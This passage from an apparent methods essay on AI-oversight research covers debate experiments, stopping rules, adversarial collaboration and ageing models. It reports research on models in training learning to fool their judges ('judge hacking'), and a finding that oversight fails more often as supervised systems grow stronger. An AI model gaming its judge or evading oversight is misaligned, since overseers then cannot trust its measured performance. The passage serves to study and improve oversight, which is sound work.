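*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the speed at which a model in training learns to fool its judge depends on the judge's ability or on the judge's lead over the model. Wang trained two small models against several judges in a crossed design with seven stages. The rules were fixed in advance, and before each stage Wang locked the plan with a hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. One planned comparison paired two cases for which the explanations made different predictions. If the lead sets the pace, the judge with the larger lead should have taken at least as long to fool as the other, but the model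 fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

Fixed rules do not remove the need for judgment. One of Wang's registered rules led to the conclusion that the size of the trained model mattered only with the strongest judge. Wang did not adopt that conclusion because the effect disappeared at another threshold in the plan. Readers can disagree with that decision, but they know that Wang made it and what the original rule implied.

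Wang also found that judges of similar size from three model families differed greatly in how deeply training could fool them. The hypothetical team should therefore add a second model judge before drawing conclusions about model judges in general.

### When to stop

The team also needs to decide when to give up. Suppose it starts with a 0.6 probability that debate helps and agrees to move its effort elsewhere if that falls below 0.1. The number of null results this takes depends on how well the team has checked its auxiliary hypotheses. Using the same illustrative chances as in the earlier Bayesian example:

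| State of the auxiliaries | Null results needed to go below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Checked, with a 0.9 chance of holding in each study | 2 |
| Unchecked, with a separate 0.3 chance of holding in each study | 8 |
| Unchecked, with one shared 0.3 chance of holding in every study | 42 |

The last figure is so high because one shared fault can explain all the failures, as in the example with five null results. A stopping rule therefore helps little if a team never checks its set-up.

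The threshold should depend on what else the team could do. If another oversight method would cost as much to study, would be as valuable if it worked, and has a 20% chance of working, then 0.2 is a more sensible threshold than 0.1. Team members with different priors can instead agree on how much evidence would be enough to stop. Two null results from well-checked studies favour "debate does not help" by about 28 to 1, whatever their priors. Someone who began with a 0.9 probability that debate helps would still be at 0.24, above either threshold, but could have agreed beforehand to stop when the evidence reached 20 to 1.

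A limit on untested excuses would also help. The team might allow two at a time, each with a written prediction, a person responsible for testing it and a deadline. Someone would have to test or withdraw one before offering a third. If a deadline passed without a test, the team would make funding decisions as if the excuse had failed, even though it might still be true. The same limit should apply to people who use untested assumptions to dismiss successful experiments.

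Any such rule will sometimes end work that was about to succeed, but the harm is smaller if it binds only one team and others can continue. The team can also say what would make it resume the work, such as a new way of training debaters that passes the checks.

### Agreeing with an opponent beforehand

People who expect a study to fail are often good at spotting its weak assumptions. In an adversarial collaboration, a defender and a critic design a study together and agree beforehand how to interpret its results. Uygun Tunç and Tunç report that psychologists have seldom done this, and that when they have, they ran isolated tests, which left the two sides unable to agree on what mixed results meant.

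A planned series of experiments makes agreement easier because the two sides need only agree on conditional statements, such as "if this model is a fair stand-in for human judges, a null result counts against debate for human oversight". A critic who distrusts model judges and a defender who trusts them can both accept that statement, so they do not have to accept the same measures.

Elasky's team and the forum commenter who doubted that its critic was a real debater could each list the assumptions they consider doubtful and give a probability that debate will help in each of the four comparisons. Suppose both expect a gain when the text is hidden, but for human judges who can see the text, the team gives a gain a probability of 0.8 and the commenter gives it 0.3. The hidden-text comparisons cannot settle their dispute, so they should assign more of their human judges to visible text. If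 debate then fails to help, the result favours the commenter's view by 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5 to 1. If debate helps, the result favours the team's view by 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in the title of a 2006 talk whether adversarial collaboration is least feasible when people need it most. Opponents who disagree deeply may never settle on a design, but each side can still say publicly which results would change its mind. Readers can give less weight to excuses from a side that refuses.

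### Cost, overlooked assumptions and ageing models

Checks make each study more expensive but may save money overall. If each human judgment takes 20 minutes, 2,400 of them take 800 hours, or $16,000 at $20 an hour, and the checks and models cost extra. Even if the checks doubled the price of each study, two checked studies would cost half as much as the eight unchecked ones needed to reach the same threshold. The team would also run the checks first, so a serious fault would stop the project before it had paid for most of the judgments.

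AI can do much of the remaining work. In Wang's project, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and calculated the statistics, while Wang designed each stage and reviewed the results. Model judgments are also easy to collect, and Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 of them alongside 507 human judgments. But experiments on human oversight still need human judges.

A harder objection is that nobody can list every assumption in advance. Uygun-Tunc accepts in *What is an informative replication?* that researchers can never rule out a hidden false assumption, and argues that good tests only reduce the number of alternative explanations. Even successful experiments rely on conditions that their designers do not understand. Kenton and colleagues say they cannot explain in detail why debate kept their judge's performance stable, so they could not have listed everything that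 stability depended on.

The plan therefore has to allow for assumptions that researchers notice only later. St Quinton and Trafimow describe a researcher who reads another's registered assumptions, notices that an important one is missing, and repeats the study taking it into account. If the prediction now succeeds, the theory may not have been at fault the first time, but another failure is stronger evidence against it. Registration still allows a theory to be rescued this way, and it shows the second researcher which assumptions the first had already considered.

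Models also change faster than researchers can finish a series of studies. The debaters in Carro's study were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but by the month the study appeared, Wang was using Claude Opus 5.5. A defender can always say that the newest model would have argued better.

The best reply is to state the conclusions in terms of measured skill instead of model names. "Debate did not help lay judges when the debaters found 80% of planted errors" is still informative after the company withdraws the model. When a new model appears, the team can repeat the checks in days. If the new model finds 82% of the errors, the team has little reason to discard the earlier result. If it finds 98%, the team has good reason to repeat the main study, and should include some of the old transcripts to check that the judges have not changed too.

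Experimenters also need to measure the range over which a success holds. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A gain measured with debaters who lead the judge by ten points may disappear when they lead by forty. Debaters will also eventually find nearly all the planted errors, and the test will then no longer show how much better the next model is.
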